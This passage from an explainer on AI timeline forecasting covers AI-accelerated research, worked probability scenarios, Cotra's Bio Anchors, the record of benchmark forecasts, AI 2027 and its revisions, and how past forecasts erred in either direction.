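But better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software efficiency lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold goes back to 1. The true threshold is probably between these cases, because the benefits of some ideas show up only in large runs. Anthropic's pace apparently doubled without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that experiments have not been a hard limit so far. However, its compute was still growing, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic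 redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

AI labour needs compute as well. From an OpenAI chart, dprkay estimates that a researcher near the top of the range used $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks it could double only a few more times before becoming unsustainable.

Another objection is that the steps AI can't yet do would limit the speedup. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast, or twice as fast if AI did half. Choosing which question to pursue may be one of the slow steps, and the short time horizons that Naam found in OpenAI's and Google's own research suggest there are others. This is a strong objection to predictions of a runaway acceleration soon, but a weaker one to predictions of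 a temporary acceleration, because the limit rises as models take over more of the work.

The last objection concerns scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits grow with training compute. If part of the measured historical savings came from larger training runs, estimates of $r$ based on those savings are too high, because compute would hardly grow during a software-driven acceleration.

Davidson accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each model with one from a few months before. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises only 1.5-fold in three months. If an older design's benefit grows later, that growth also cancels out, because both models in the next comparison use that design.

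In Davidson's invented example, the correction reduces a yearly saving from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which would lower $r$ by about a quarter. That hardly matters if $r$ is 2, but it would turn an $r$ of 1.2 into 0.9. Until companies publish the comparisons Davidson asks for, forecasters should lower their estimates of $r$ slightly without treating the objection as decisive.

### Adding the feedback to a forecast

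A forecaster should first check how much of the AI-driven speedup the trend already includes. METR's time horizon doubled every 6.5 months over the long run but has recently doubled every 3.6 months. Dividing 6.5 by the AI-driven speedup of 1.7 gives 3.8 months, so the recent trend could already include all of the speedup. The match may be a coincidence, since the speedup was measured at one company and reasoning also shortened the doubling time. Still, dividing 3.6 by 1.7, to get about two months, would risk counting the speedup twice.

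Only further acceleration belongs in a separate feedback scenario, which needs a stated probability. The 49% from the simulations is a reasonable starting point, but it is the probability of acceleration in a model of automated research with fixed chips. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will automate enough of the work in time to affect the date, the probability of the feedback scenario is about $0.6 \times 0.49$, or 30%.

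The example below applies this to the earlier target of a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in OpenAI's own research, which was 6.4 doublings away in November 2026. In the feedback scenario, each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. The other two probabilities are also judgments.

| Scenario | Probability | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback strengthens | 30% | 14 months | Early 2028 |
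| Recent pace continues | 45% | 23 months | Autumn 2028 |
| Pace returns to the long-run trend | 25% | 42 months | Spring 2030 |

On these assumptions, the ability has a 30% chance of arriving by early 2028 and a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Each date also needs its own margin of error, because the starting horizon is uncertain. If the doubling time shortens again in 2027 while compute grows at its usual rate, the forecaster should raise the probability for early 2028. If the doubling time stays near 3.6 months, the forecaster should instead raise the probability for the end of 2028.

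## How forecasts based on scaling have fared

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that exponential growth in computing would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed and still open forecasts, lists this as a failure. Since 2020, forecasts that can be checked against measurements have mostly been too late, though some have been too early. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a forecaster's assumptions about compute, algorithms and test scores are easier to check than the final date.

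### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, was the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra, who now works at METR, proceeded in four steps:

1. She made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train AGI, each based on a comparison with biology. Some started from how much the human brain computes and from the length of the tasks an AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution.
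2. She weighted these guesses, the "anchors", by how plausible they seemed.
3. She projected how much compute developers would be able to buy each year.
4. She added the savings from better algorithms and found when effective compute would reach the requirement.

Cotra's original median date was about 2053. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI that improves AI, had a median of 2043.

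In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with what happened over the next six years, using a 2025 report card by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to the report card, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms gave a further threefold gain. Cotra had assumed a gain of only 1.3-fold a year from algorithms, which implies 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. She came close on spending and chip prices but didn't account for training runs getting longer.

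A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, and Alexander estimates that effective compute had to grow from there by a factor of $10^{12}$. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, that takes $12/\log_{10}(g)$ years.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
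| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she allowed for a wide range of requirements and expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

On these figures, about three quarters of the error in the growth rate came from algorithms, as Alexander concludes. But threefold is only one of the published estimates of how much better algorithms save each year. Epoch AI now thinks physical compute has grown fivefold a year, and Gundlach estimates the algorithmic saving at 1.6-fold. With those two numbers, effective compute grew eightfold a year, and three quarters of the error came from physical compute. In both cases, effective compute grew more than twice as fast as Cotra expected.

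The low figure for algorithms came mainly from a single study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra doubled this to about 32 months because she reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but had no way to do so with AGI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. Without the doubling, the simplified calculation gives 2038 instead of 2042. Alexander adds that matching AlexNet was an easy target with little room left for improvement, and that algorithms improve much faster on harder ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

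Critics focused more on the anchors than on the algorithms, but the anchors turned out to matter less. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and Alexander says the estimates barely change if only the most plausible one is kept, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days. nostalgebraist argued early on that such a complicated model might depend mainly on one or two inputs, and named growth in computing power as the main one and algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for important inputs where she should have used ranges. This made the forecast overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

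Other critics thought the method was too optimistic about AI progress. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* gives reasons why the model designs of 2022 might never scale to AGI, and points out that nobody knew how to define a set of designs that contained one that would. If Lin is right, even the evolution anchor isn't an upper limit on the compute needed. The question remains open because AGI has not clearly arrived. The evidence so far shows that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but not that the corrected date is right.

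Cotra's more recent forecasts have also been too slow. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a work week.

### Forecasts of test scores

Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade because each has a specified test and date. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table compares forecasts from this contest with later ones.

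| Forecast | Measure and date | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU, mid-2022 | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
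| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| LEAP panel, 2025 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| LEAP panel, 2025 | Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Six of the eight results came sooner than predicted. The two that came later were both on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. In Steinhardt's contest, one result also fell short of the forecast, on a test of whether image classifiers withstand images altered to fool them.

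The MATH result shows which inputs the forecasters missed. Google's Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, reasoned step by step, and took a majority vote over many answers. It scored 33.6% with one answer per problem, so voting added about 17 points. As early as 2022, much of the improvement came from better data and more inference compute, which a forecast based only on model size leaves out.

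The last four rows come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel of experts, in August 2025. His forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than those of most participants, and the typical forecast missed by more than his did. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected some of the slowest progress, as did the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

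Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, but on an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

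The lower-than-predicted score on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* considers whether faulty questions held scores down, but estimates that only 5% to 10% are faulty. Existing models had together solved 87% of the problems, so a score near the predicted 88% was almost within reach. Epoch AI thinks chance may partly explain the miss and advises forecasters as a group not to conclude much from it.

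### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

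Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and raised this to 75% in July 2026. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would arrive after 32 months, in December 2027. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also set too high a starting value for the input most relevant to the later dates, which was how much AI was already speeding up software research. By their revised estimate, the speedup at the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally assumed for early 2025.

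*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a similar overestimate. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs could bring a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 1.8 doublings short, or roughly eight months behind at that year's doubling time of about 135 days. The expected inputs did grow, but they produced steady progress rather than the jump Greenblatt had thought possible.

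These results led forecasters to move their dates later. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, records in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 in mid-2024 to 2028 in April 2025 and to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Eli Lifland, who wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo, moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. Both were responding to real evidence, including errors they had found in their own model, but within a year they had moved their dates earlier again.

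### Predictions of a stall

Some forecasters have predicted that progress would stop or slow sharply. For example, some people inferred an AI winter from OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, but it never came.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Similar reports followed in 2025, when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 disappointed many people. These reports were right about OpenAI's pretraining, since the loss curve OpenAI published in 2026 is nearly flat over this period. But AI as a whole kept improving, contrary to what some readers concluded. Time horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to Greenblatt, compared with about 210 days historically. The improvement came largely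 from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The stronger prediction, that pretraining would bring no further gains, proved wrong when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026.

Ord expected slower progress in 2026 and was wrong. Nobody can yet judge whether progress will slow from 2027 onwards, as Ord expects, or whether Sutskever is right that larger training runs are no longer the main source of progress.

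In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They thought developers were already near the limit of high-quality text and saw strong commercial pressure towards smaller models, so scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be finished. They also argued that no regularity governs which new abilities appear, which is too broad a claim for abilities that models have begun to show. Their main claim can't yet be judged, and may never be, because developers have added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, so nobody has tested scaling alone. If AGI arrives by that mixed route, the claim will still be true, but it won't have helped anyone estimate the date.

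Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. The solution of open mathematical problems in 2026 is strong evidence against this, at least for problems whose answers a program or an expert can check. But their warning that a trend line doesn't show when it will end still holds. Processor clock speeds, their example, rose for decades and then stopped rising in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much. To answer that objection, a forecaster has to examine the chips, money and power behind the trend, because its steadiness so far doesn't show that it will continue.

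### The revisions of November 2026

Forecasters began moving their dates earlier again in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also started to rely less on time horizons, because it was unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

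On 10 November, the AI Futures Project made a much larger revision in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

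The update was large because the evidence surprised them. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November, which is the figure they derive from METR's report. They tried several methods for turning it into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
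| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all four methods depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic. If METR has misjudged the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. The forecast in the first row also uses the structure of a model that had just failed to predict the evidence. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model's runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted date moved later.

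In the same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. It added that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, part of the jump in November was a response to older evidence rather than to changes that month.

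Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later became less comfortable with that position. One objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is weak evidence about whether the resulting systems would be superhuman in fields where data is slow to collect. Another is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration but did not rule out compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

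Tadepalli also doubts the size of that help. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers are about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying the overall figure by the 1.24 for experiments gives about 1.4, compared with 1.9 in METR's main analysis. But the survey compared newer models with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher.

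These objections are a good reason to give less weight to the earliest dates. They don't make the forecasts of late 2025 credible again, because progress on measured tasks had already been faster than those forecasts predicted before METR's report. The 2027 forecasts can't be judged yet. The first method requires Anthropic's pace to rise further during the first half of 2027, so such a rise would be one early sign in their favor.

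### Which errors pointed which way

Forecasters predicted dates that were too late when they underestimated the growth of effective compute, as Cotra did, or overlooked reasoning and specialised training, as in forecasts for the MATH benchmark. They also did so when they expected a trend that had sped up to return to its earlier pace. All but the first of these errors can occur even when a forecast's compute figures are perfect, which supports the critics of the narrow reading.

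Forecasts came out too early when forecasters expected a smooth trend to jump, overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers, or assumed that scores would climb to the top of a benchmark without slowing. Neglecting algorithms can also make a forecast too early. Moravec, for example, extrapolated the growth of computing power without knowing how long it would take to find methods that could use it.

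People tend to remember AI forecasts differently, as nearly always too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to confirm this. Four of the five predictions it listed as settled by September 2026 had failed, including the claims that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

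The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample. The form of the predictions also biases the record, because a claim that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early. The researchers who expected AI to need until 2054 to solve a Millennium problem seem to have been 28 years too late, but they missed no deadline that anyone could record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only failures and open cases, so its success rate is necessarily zero.

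The count of six early results out of eight has its own biases. Developers compete to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so fast progress is more likely there than on an average task. Five of the six also either fall in 2025 and 2026 or, like the MATH result, owe much to step-by-step reasoning, so the six are closer to one or two independent surprises than to six.

The two records also cover different things. Panels mostly forecast how well models would do on tests, and they usually expected slower progress than occurred. Several of the famous failures were forecasts of how soon employers or hospitals would use AI in place of people, and they expected this too early. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The record on test scores is the better guide to when a model will first have a dangerous capability. The record on adoption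 shows that widespread use can come much later, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to change how they work.
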